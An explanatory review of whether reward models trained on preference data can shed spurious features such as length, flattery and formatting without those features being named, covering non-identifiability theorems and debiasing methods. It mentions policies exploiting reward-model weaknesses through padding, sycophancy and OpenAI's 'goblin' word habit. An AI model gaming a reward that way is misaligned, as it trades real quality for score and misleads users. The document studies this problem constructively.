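# Whether spurious features can be removed from reward models without specifying what counts as spurious

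## What is a spurious feature in preference data?

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which developers use as a measure of the answer's quality. It learns to score answers from records of people or other AI systems choosing between two answers to the same question. Developers then train a language model to give answers that score well. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the main ways companies shape how chatbots behave.

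A reward model learns whatever predicts the choices recorded in preference data. That includes accuracy, which people want, but often also length and flattery, though few people would ask for a chatbot that pads its answers and flatters them. Researchers call these unwanted predictors spurious features, and they have several methods for removing one once it has been identified. It is much less clear whether anyone can remove one that nobody has identified, and part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as spurious.

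### From choices to scores

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Someone, often the annotator, writes a prompt. One or more language models generate candidate responses. A judge, usually a person, then picks the better one. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records the choice. The second step matters because a model can learn from the labels only about properties on which the two responses differ. For example, if the two responses in every pair were equally long, the data would contain no information about whether judges prefer longer responses.

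*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many different language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator chose the second answer, which was both the accurate one and the longer one, at 33 words against two. The label records the choice but not the reason for it.

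The example throughout is a slightly simplified version of that situation. Two responses may differ in accuracy and length, and the label records which one the annotator chose.

To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

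Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r(x, y)$ the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95.

Training looks for the scoring function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $n$ pairs, numbered by $i$, that means minimizing the loss

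$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

The loss is small when chosen responses score much higher than rejected ones, and it grows when rejected responses score higher. In practice, developers take an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to lower the loss. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Liu and colleagues write that only reward differences are identifiable, meaning that under the model's assumptions, even unlimited data would determine the differences but not the absolute level.

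Suppose the score is a weighted sum of accuracy and length. Training is then a logistic regression on the differences in accuracy and length within each pair. If the accurate answer is nearly always the longer one, as in the South African president example, a large weight on accuracy alone fits the labels about as well as a large weight on length alone, and the loss contains nothing that identifies which of the two features is spurious.

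The score then becomes a target. Policy optimization means training a language model (the "policy") to raise the reward model's score, or selecting among its outputs for the same purpose. The usual training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

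where $\pi$ is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the positive number $\tau$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because an imperfect reward model has weaknesses that a policy can exploit. If the score contains even a modest weight on length, writing more is an easy way to raise it, probably easier than being right more often. Carried far enough, this leads to over-optimization, in which the score goes on rising while true quality stalls or falls.

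### Three meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it arises from chance or a third variable rather than from one quantity causing the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. In the most common usage, found in 126 papers, a correlation is spurious when it fails to generalize beyond the training data. Other papers used the term for correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that a human would not use, or that were harmful, and many papers combined several of these criteria.

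Carried over to preference data, the usages come down to three meanings.

- Non-causal: the feature has no effect on the choice. Change the length of an answer and nothing else, and annotators choose as before.
- Unstable: the feature's correlation with the choice breaks in new data, with other annotators, other prompts or other language models.
- Unendorsed: the feature does affect the choice, but people would not stand by its influence if they reflected on it.

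These can come apart. Bell and Wang give the case of tides and moonlight: the range of the tide predicts how bright the night will be, because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is non-causal and yet stable enough to be useful. Length can satisfy any one of the three meanings without the other two:

| Situation | Non-causal? | Unstable? | Unendorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge accuracy alone, and accurate answers go on being longer | Yes | No | No, since length has no influence to disown |
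| Annotators rightly want detail on open-ended questions, and the model later serves people who want one-line facts | No | Yes | No |
| Annotators skim and take length as a sign of effort, and so does everyone else | No | No | Yes |

Real data seldom fit so neatly into one row. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that a language model had written at three levels of quality, set through the prompt. The better piece was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons. For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers kept the "excellent" piece, had the model write a new version of the weaker piece that was longer than the excellent one, and gave the new pair to the same lawyer. The excellent piece's win rate fell from 70.3 per cent to 43.7 per cent.

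This appears to rule out the non-causal reading, since reversing the lengths reversed the majority. It also shows that length was a fragile sign of the quality the researchers had built in, because the link held almost perfectly until someone generated the responses differently. It does not show whether the lawyers would endorse their choices. Yang and colleagues say that their design does not separate a bias towards length from a response to substance, because the longer version may have contained more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed its quality in other ways. If the lawyers were choosing the extra analysis, they would have no reason to retract their choices.

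In medicine, people seem less likely to endorse a preference for longer answers on reflection. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares pairwise preferences over answers to clinical cases with scores on safety-critical criteria. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with safety. Few people would knowingly trade safety for length, but that is a judgement about what they would say on reflection, and the labels cannot confirm it. The judgement also doesn't carry over to other kinds of question. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the influence of length, but its limitations section leaves open whether human preference is independent of length. People tend to rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and some prompts explicitly ask for a long answer.

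Defining spurious features in causal terms still requires this judgement. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, Meta, 2025) describes spurious correlations as ones that do not reflect true causal relationships. Yet its diagram of how labels arise has an arrow running directly from the spurious factor, for instance length, to the human label, so length does cause the choice. Length is spurious there because it lies outside the "true" reward, and a footnote explains that "true" stands for the user's belief about what is true. The decision about which arrow to cut therefore depends on a person's view of what ought to count.

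A reward model stands in for somebody's standard of quality, so spurious features should be defined relative to that standard. A genuine feature is a property that the intended standard rewards, while a spurious feature is one that predicts preference labels but that the standard does not reward. This definition covers both the annotators who skimmed and those who cared only about accuracy because, as Movva and colleagues note, a feature need not be causal for a model to learn it. A model that has learned to reward length will do so even when a response is inaccurate. A feature is partly genuine if the standard rewards it in some contexts or up to some amount, but the reward model rewards it beyond that. Detail in a legal memorandum is probably an example.

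The drawback of this definition is that it depends on an intended standard outside the data. An experimenter can test whether length affects choices and can collect new data to see whether a correlation holds. Neither method shows what the intended standard is, except to the extent that the labels reflect it, and Bell and Wang observe that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly.

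### The features nobody has named

Some spurious features are well known. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators tend to choose the longer response, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. The preference for agreement leads models to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Formatting is also a spurious feature. Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, answers with headings, lists and bold type win more often even at equal length.

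A developer who knows about a bias can measure it and try to reduce it, but the results are mixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, in a setup close to the running example. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded version of it (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). A model free of length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how, when a reward model relies on several correlated spurious features,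 suppressing one can redirect optimization towards another.

The list of known biases is also incomplete. In reward models already in use, Fein and colleagues found two biases that earlier work had not described in this form: sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers.

OpenAI discovered a stranger case only after training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a check for verbal tics showed that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent. The rise did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second look. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot,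 accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

OpenAI does not describe that reward as a model trained on preference pairs, and may have built it some other way, but the failure is of the same kind. A reward meant to encourage playfulness also favored the word "goblin", and the habit spread to conversations where the Nerdy setting was off. No designer would have listed goblins as a feature to guard against. OpenAI had to identify the feature before it could withdraw the reward and filter creature words out of its training data. The other words it found included "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of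 "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to restrain it with a written instruction instead.

A stray "goblin" in a response does little harm, but a reward that favoured false confidence in medical answers would do much more, and users might not have such a conspicuous word to report.

### What a designer can supply

"Without specifying what is spurious" can mean several things, because a designer can give a training method more or less help. From the most explicit kind of information to the least:

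1. The attribute itself. The designer says that length is spurious and the method acts on length. Wang and colleagues do this by sorting responses into bins by length and penalizing the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs from bin to bin.
2. A surrogate, which is a measured variable that stands for the spurious feature. A word count can stand for padding, and an opening such as "Yes, you are right" can stand for flattery.
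3. Environments, which are labelled parts of the data, such as one source or one period, in which spurious correlations may differ from those elsewhere. Flippant jokes, for example, go with winning on Reddit and with losing in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, according to Movva and colleagues. The designer supplies the boundaries between the parts and leaves the features unnamed.
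4. Ties, which are pairs of responses that someone declares equally good. Two equally accurate answers of different length, marked as a tie, teach the model to ignore whatever differs between them.
5. A rubric, which is a written list of the properties that make a response good. It describes the genuine features and leaves the spurious ones to fall outside the list.
6. A few judged examples. Fein and colleagues feed a reward model some verbose and some concise correct answers, average its internal activations over each group, and take the difference as a direction to subtract. The data needed are few, but somebody had to know that verbosity was the thing to contrast.
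7. Nothing beyond the preference pairs, apart from a generic prior: a preference among models that names no particular feature, such as a preference for simple ones.

The order is rough, since a tie between two answers that differ only in length comes close to naming length as spurious, and a vague rubric may convey less than a few well-chosen examples. Still, each step down the list generally requires the designer to know less in advance about what will go wrong, and relies more on the data and on assumptions about how spurious features behave. The question is how far down the list a designer can go and still remove the padding from the longer answer without also removing the detail that people wanted.

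## Why can two opposite accounts of what matters fit the same preference labels?

Even unlimited preference pairs, with perfect measurements of accuracy and length, may not show which of the two the judges cared about. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example in which two processes produce identical data, although a different feature is genuine in each. The example is about classification, where a program learns to predict a label from features, but it also applies to preference pairs after one correction.

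### Two processes, one table

In the original example, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so is each of two features. Feature 1 matches the label 75 per cent of the time and feature 2 matches it 85 per cent of the time. To turn this into preference data, let the label record which of two responses the judge chose, feature 1 which response was more accurate, and feature 2 which was longer. Every pair then falls into one of four groups:

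| The chosen response was | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| more accurate and longer | 0.6375 |
| more accurate but shorter | 0.1125 |
| less accurate but longer | 0.2125 |
| less accurate and shorter | 0.0375 |

The judge chose the more accurate response in groups that add up to 0.75, and the longer response in groups that add up to 0.85.

Lin and colleagues count a feature as genuine if it directly causes the label. That fits the definition used here as long as the intended standard is whatever the judges respond to. One process that makes feature 1 genuine has three steps:

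1. Toss a fair coin to set feature 1.
2. Set the label equal to feature 1 with probability 0.75, and to the opposite value otherwise.
3. Set feature 2 equal to the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in another. With equal amounts of data from each, the average is 0.85.

The four shares are 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

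If feature 2 is genuine instead, the coin toss determines feature 2, and the label equals it with probability 0.85. Feature 1 then equals the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages 0.75. The products are the same four numbers.

The two processes would look different if the environments were kept separate, because feature 2 is unstable in one process and feature 1 is unstable in the other. Pooling the data leaves only the table, which doesn't show this difference.

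### Responses come before judgements

In both processes the label produces the spurious feature. That makes sense for images, because an experimenter can label a picture and then colour it to match. But in preference pairs the responses exist before anyone judges them, so a judge's choice cannot produce a feature such as length.

Adding a hidden quality solves this problem. Suppose one response in each pair is better overall, and the judge always recognizes and chooses it. We can then replace the label in the arithmetic with which response is better, which can influence length because it is settled before the judge sees the pair. Two accounts now fit the table above.

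In the accuracy account, accuracy contributes to quality, and the more accurate response is the better one in 75 per cent of pairs. Quality in turn affects length, perhaps because a language model that understands a question has more to write about it. The better response is longer in 85 per cent of pairs. Length does not influence the judge.

In the length account, judges want thorough answers and longer responses are more thorough, so the longer response is better in 85 per cent of pairs. The better response is also more accurate in 75 per cent of pairs, perhaps because a model makes fewer mistakes when it works through a question at length. Accuracy doesn't influence the judges, because they never check the facts.

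A third account, which assumes no hidden quality, is that judges respond to both accuracy and length. Suppose the longer response is also the more accurate one in 67.5 per cent of pairs because of how the models write. When accuracy and length favour the same response, judges choose it 94.4 per cent of the time. When they conflict, judges choose the longer response 65.4 per cent of the time. This account gives the same table. For example, 0.675 × 0.944 is 0.6375, and 0.325 × 0.654 is 0.2125.

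The three accounts differ only in what would happen if someone changed one feature and left everything else alone:

| Account | Lengthen a response, accuracy unchanged | Correct an error, length unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No effect on the choice | Judges choose it more often |
| Length | Judges choose it more often | No effect on the choice |
| Mixed | Judges choose it more often | Judges choose it more often |

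Someone who knew the mixed account was true still would not know whether length was spurious, because the numbers are the same whether or not the judges would endorse the influence of length.

### The reward model is the same in all three accounts

Suppose a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to these pairs. Call the two responses A and B. Let $a$ be +1 if A is the more accurate response and −1 if B is, and let $\ell$ be +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. The model is then

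$$P(\text{A chosen} \mid a, \ell) = \sigma(w_a a + w_\ell \ell)$$

and the weights that minimize the loss are

$$w_a = \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10, \qquad w_\ell = \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73.$$

The weights take this form because, once the choice is fixed, whether accuracy matches it is independent of whether length does. Each feature therefore multiplies the odds by its own factor, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If A is more accurate and longer, the model gives it a probability of σ(2.83), or 0.944, of being chosen. If A is more accurate but shorter, the probability is σ(−0.64), or 0.346. Both figures match the table exactly.

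The loss depends only on the table, so the weights are the same whichever account is true. Testing the model on fresh pairs from the same source would reveal no problem, because it already predicts the choices as well as these two features allow. Yet the weight on length is so much larger that the model scores the longer response higher in every pair. Under the accuracy account, this is a serious failure and the developer should remove length, but under the length account, doing so would discard the only thing the judges wanted.

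### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the example generalizes. For any pooled dataset that contains spurious features, and in which some genuine features and independent noise cause the label, another division into genuine and spurious features can generate exactly the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. This other division counts at least one of the original spurious features as genuine.

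The proof swaps the roles of the features. Write $X_v$ for the genuine feature, $X_s$ for the spurious one and $Y$ for the label. The rules of probability allow anyone to factor a joint distribution in any order:

$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid Y, X_v) \;=\; P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

The left side describes the original process, which draws the genuine feature, then the label, then the spurious feature. The right side describes the opposite process, which draws $X_s$ first. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and converts it into a label so that the label has the right probabilities given $X_s$. Finally, it draws $X_v$ the same way, given $X_s$ and the label. If there are several genuine features, the proof makes just one of them spurious and makes the spurious ones genuine. As in the example, the new process produces a feature after the label, and this can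 be fixed in the same way, by adding a hidden quality that the judge reports faithfully.

The theorem assumes that the learner has only inputs and labels, with no record of which environment each came from. It also assumes that features may give rise to labels in any way, so any conditional distribution counts as a possible mechanism, however contrived. More data would not help the learner tell the two processes apart, because they produce the same distribution of inputs and labels. The theorem does not show that both processes are equally plausible, or that any particular method will choose the wrong one.

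### Coloured digits and their reversed twin

Several research groups had published methods for finding genuine features without environment labels, and these worked on standard tests. Lin and colleagues therefore built a test that reversed the roles of the genuine and spurious features. The standard test, Coloured MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits in red or green. Shape is genuine and matches the label 75 per cent of the time, while colour is spurious and matches it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. In the reversed version, colour is genuine and matches the label 85 per cent of the time, while shape is spurious and matches it 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 70 per cent in the other. These numbers are the same as in the example above, so the pooled training data have the same statistics in both versions. In the final test,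 the spurious feature matches the label only 10 per cent of the time, so a model that relies on it does much worse than guessing.

| Method | Environments given? | Test accuracy, shape genuine (%) | Test accuracy, colour genuine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
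| Training on the genuine feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL, which Creager and colleagues proposed in 2021, first trains an ordinary model. It then uses that model to divide the examples into artificial environments, and looks for a feature whose relation to the label stays the same across them. This works if the ordinary model has learned the spurious feature. In both datasets colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the ordinary model relies mainly on colour and EIIL ends up relying on shape. Shape is the right feature for the standard test but the wrong one for its twin. LfF, which gives extra weight to the examples that a biased model gets wrong, failed on the standard test. IRM, which looks for a predictor that is optimal in every environment at once, did well on both datasets because it was given the true environments.

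The training results show how little information the methods without environments had. EIIL's training accuracy was 72.5 per cent on one dataset and 74.0 per cent on the other, and LfF's was 76.7 and 76.6 per cent. A developer could not have told from these figures which dataset was which.

A separate simulation by Lin and colleagues points to the same weakness. They made the spurious feature match the label about 85 per cent of the time on average. When the genuine feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time, average test accuracy was 59.7 per cent with ordinary training and 64.9 per cent with EIIL. When the genuine feature matched it 90 per cent of the time, accuracy rose to 75.4 per cent with ordinary training but fell to 38.4 per cent with EIIL, probably because the first model had then learned the genuine feature as well.

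Giving such a method more freedom to sort the examples doesn't help. If it can use the labels while sorting, it can put the pairs where the judge chose A into one environment and the pairs where the judge chose B into the other. The environment then determines the label, so even a genuine feature no longer predicts the label in the same way in both environments. Lin and colleagues prove that their procedure discards genuine features in this situation.

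In the preference example, a method like EIIL would tend to discard length because length is the stronger predictor. It would do so under both accounts, but discarding length is right only under the accuracy account.

### Earlier results of the same kind

Statisticians have known for decades that different explanations can generate the same data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

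A closer parallel is independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate source signals from recordings that mix them. Recovery is possible if the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is not possible in general if the mixing can be any nonlinear function and each observation is an independent draw. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe this case as "seriously unidentifiable". Later researchers restored identifiability by adding information. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) uses the order of observations in time, and other methods use an additional measured variable.

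Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for programs that try to discover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and position. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new factor depends on all the old ones while the distribution of images stays the same. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random starting values and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

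Those programs had no labels, but Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that adding preference labels does not in general remove the difficulty.

### Does a worst-case theorem matter for real data?

These theorems allow any mechanism, but real data are not so arbitrary. Locatello and colleagues say of their own result that the processes behind real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. A defender of EIIL could add that it scored 67.2 per cent on the standard coloured digits, slightly more than IRM, without any environment labels. If spurious features are usually the ones a model picks up most readily, a developer might reasonably rely on that tendency.

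Locatello and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both reply that these methods depend on an assumption about the data, which researchers should state. For EIIL, the assumption is that an ordinary model learns mainly the spurious feature. A preference for simple models is another possible assumption. Either may hold for a particular dataset, but the labels cannot confirm it, because they would be the same if the spurious and genuine features swapped roles.

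This reply seems right to the extent that reversed twins occur, and they are plausible in preference data. Someone who asks for the name of a president wants one line, while lawyers like those in Yang and colleagues' study may want the longer analysis. A developer who pools such questions cannot assume that the more predictive feature is the spurious one.

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. They then assume that one feature remains the stronger predictor in every environment, and write that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. It does not seem to, because the counterexample satisfies this assumption under both processes and the pooled tables are still identical. Feature 2 is the stronger predictor in every environment,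 with 80 and 90 per cent against 75 when it is spurious, and 85 per cent against 80 and 70 when it is genuine.

Chen and colleagues' theorem also requires that the method can split the training examples into groups so that the spurious part's relation to the label does not hold across all of them. That condition appears to be what separates the two processes. The method has practical value. On two synthetic datasets where the spurious part was the stronger predictor, it scored 76.4 and 72.5 per cent, against 51.4 and 42.7 per cent for ordinary training, though these tests did not include a reversed twin.

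### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on reward models also gets around the theorem by adding assumptions. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) accept that the genuine features are "generally unidentifiable without further assumptions" when there is no surrogate for the spurious feature. They assume that the data come from several annotators, that every annotator responds to all the genuine features, and that no spurious feature influences every annotator. Under some further technical conditions, including that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of features, the genuine features become identifiable as a group. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature that influences every annotator would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. The method would therefore keep length as a feature if every annotator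 were impressed by it. Their experiments cover only the easier case, in which the designer has a surrogate.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) contains another proof of identifiability for reward models, which assumes that environments affect the data only through the spurious features. This assumption would be false if, for example, one environment contained trivia questions and another legal memoranda, and people wanted different things from each. The designer does not have to name a spurious feature such as length, but does have to know that the intended standard is the same in both environments.

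Even learners with environment labels may be unable to identify the genuine features. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, no amount of data identifies the genuine features if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. In one of their simulations, increasing a measure of how much this relationship differs between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of genuine features that the method selected from 20 to 100 per cent. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that when training environments are very similar, the usual practical version of IRM can accept a spurious feature as genuine.

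Zhou and colleagues also argue that identifiability may not be enough. They construct problems in which the data determine the answer and an exhaustive search would find it, but no fast algorithm can if an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related problem holds. These problems are worst cases. Fast methods work under more favourable conditions, for example when genuine and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment.

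What preference data can reveal can also depend on the form of the question put to judges. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) examines how the rewards of different options are correlated. Choices between two options cannot identify these correlations, whereas choices of the best of three can. This finding does not separate accuracy from length, but it shows that collecting a different kind of preference data may identify something that the original kind could not.

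## What can more or better preference data settle?

A developer who suspects that a reward model has learned to reward length could collect more preference pairs, or pairs of a different kind. Whether that helps depends on why longer responses win, and there are three cases.

- Companion: judges ignore length. Longer responses win more often only because they tend to be more accurate, and the reward model can measure accuracy.
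- Stand-in: judges ignore length, but they respond to a quality that the reward model cannot measure well, and length is a sign of that quality.
- Influence: length itself sways judges, who would choose a response more often if it were longer and otherwise the same.

In the numerical example above, the accuracy account is a stand-in case, because length signals a hidden quality. The length and mixed accounts are both influence cases. More pairs of the same kind can remove the weight on length only if length is a companion and the pairs vary in the right way.

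### Pairs in which accuracy and length come apart

If length correlates with accuracy but doesn't itself affect judges' choices, the developer needs pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other is longer. Judges who ignore length will choose the more accurate response as often in these pairs as in any others, and a reward model that gives weight to length will predict their choices badly. The difference in length has to vary among pairs with the same difference in accuracy, a requirement statisticians call overlap.

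More data does not help without overlap. Suppose the more accurate response is longer in every pair. Then $a$ always equals $\ell$, the difference in scores is $(w_a + w_\ell)a$, and the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making reward models robust, uses the same argument to prove that ordinary training cannot always determine whether a feature such as length affects the choice. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated comparisons in which a genuine and a spurious feature differed only together. The true weights were 0.1 for the genuine feature and 0 for the spurious one, but the trained reward model gave weight to the spurious feature, and more comparisons of the same kind did not remove that weight.

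Quality and length overlap almost completely in the legal comparisons by Yang and colleagues. Only 7 in every 1,000 pairs separate the two, so the correlation between "better" and "longer" is about 0.986. In a linear approximation, this correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated weights by 1/(1 − 0.986²), or about 36, so a developer would need roughly 36 times as many pairs to estimate the two weights as precisely as if quality and length were uncorrelated. It would probably be cheaper to generate responses whose length varies independently of their quality.

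Moya and colleagues show that scarce overlap can lead a language model to rely on irrelevant attributes. They fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 comparisons between invented hotels. The labels depended only on attributes such as price, distance and star rating, but lobby size, building age and number of employees correlated almost perfectly with overall quality. The model picked the better hotel in 92 per cent of test pairs that resembled the training pairs. Its accuracy fell to 74 per cent when the irrelevant attributes no longer correlated with quality, and to 64 per cent when the correlation was reversed. A model that had learned exactly how price, distance and rating combine would not have needed lobby size, but hardly any of the training pairs required it to learn that.

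### Why spurious weight can survive unlimited data

Moya and colleagues also prove that spurious weight can persist no matter how many preference pairs a developer collects. Their main results concern direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assume a log-linear policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The same analysis covers a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, and the formulas below are for that reward model.

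Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, divided into genuine features (marked $c$, for "causal") and spurious ones (marked $s$). The result depends on two averages over unlimited pairs:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

$\mu_s$ is the mean difference in spurious features between winners and losers. If it is not zero, for example because winners are longer on average, there is "mean spurious bias". $\Sigma_{sc}$ measures how much differences in spurious features vary with differences in genuine ones. If it is not zero, for example because the more accurate response tends to be longer, there is "correlation leakage".

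When score differences are small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4}$, and the weights that minimize the loss satisfy $\Sigma w = 2\mu$. Solving for the spurious weights and rearranging gives

$$w_s = 2\,\big(\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}\big)^{-1}\big(\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c\big)$$

The theorem states that $w_s$ is "generically" nonzero if there is mean spurious bias or correlation leakage. It requires $\Sigma$ to be invertible, which rules out a complete lack of overlap.

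With only accuracy and length, each coded as +1 or −1, the formula is much simpler:

$$w_\ell = \frac{2(\mu_\ell - s\,\mu_a)}{1 - s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the correlation between accuracy and length. In the numerical example, the longer response wins 85 per cent of the time, so $\mu_\ell$ is 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.7. Similarly, $\mu_a$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.35. The approximation gives a weight on length of about 1.20, which is below the exact weight of 1.73 because some choice probabilities are too far from one half.

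Leakage can also make the weight in the formula negative. If longer responses are more accurate but win only half the time, $\mu_\ell$ is zero and the reward model penalizes length. This penalty reflects a real pattern in the data, since longer responses must be losing more often than their accuracy would predict.

A second theorem concerns what happens when the trained model meets new data. Let $J_Q(w)$ be the average log-probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to people's choices in deployment. Let $\hat{w}$ be the weights learned from $n$ training pairs, $w_{\text{train}}$ the weights that unlimited training pairs would give, and $w_Q$ the best weights for deployment. The shortfall in deployment has two parts:

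$$J_Q(w_Q) - J_Q(\hat{w}) = \underbrace{J_Q(w_Q) - J_Q(w_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(w_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat{w})}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Under some technical conditions, the estimation part shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small error from regularization. The shift part does not depend on $n$. Spurious weight does little harm while winners remain longer than losers by the same margin. If that margin shrinks or reverses, the model's performance falls, to a first approximation, by half the weight times the change in the margin.

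### The assumption behind the theorem

This result seems to conflict with a basic fact about logistic regression. Suppose judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on genuine features, all of which the reward model measures. With overlap and unlimited data, the best weight on every spurious feature is then zero.

For example, suppose judges choose the more accurate response 75 per cent of the time, regardless of length, and the more accurate response is longer in 67.5 per cent of pairs. The longer response then wins 58.75 per cent of the time, so $\mu_\ell$ is 0.175. The correlation $s$ is 0.35, so the data contain both a mean spurious bias and correlation leakage. But the weight on length is zero, because $s\mu_a$ is 0.35 × 0.5, which is also 0.175.

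The word "generically" reconciles the two results. The proof lets $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ take any values, so the two terms cancel only by coincidence. When judges respond only to measured genuine features, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are no longer free, because length's advantage is then exactly what its correlation with accuracy predicts. Moya and colleagues do assume that changing spurious features alone would not change people's preferences, but the proof never uses this assumption, and they note that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry judges.

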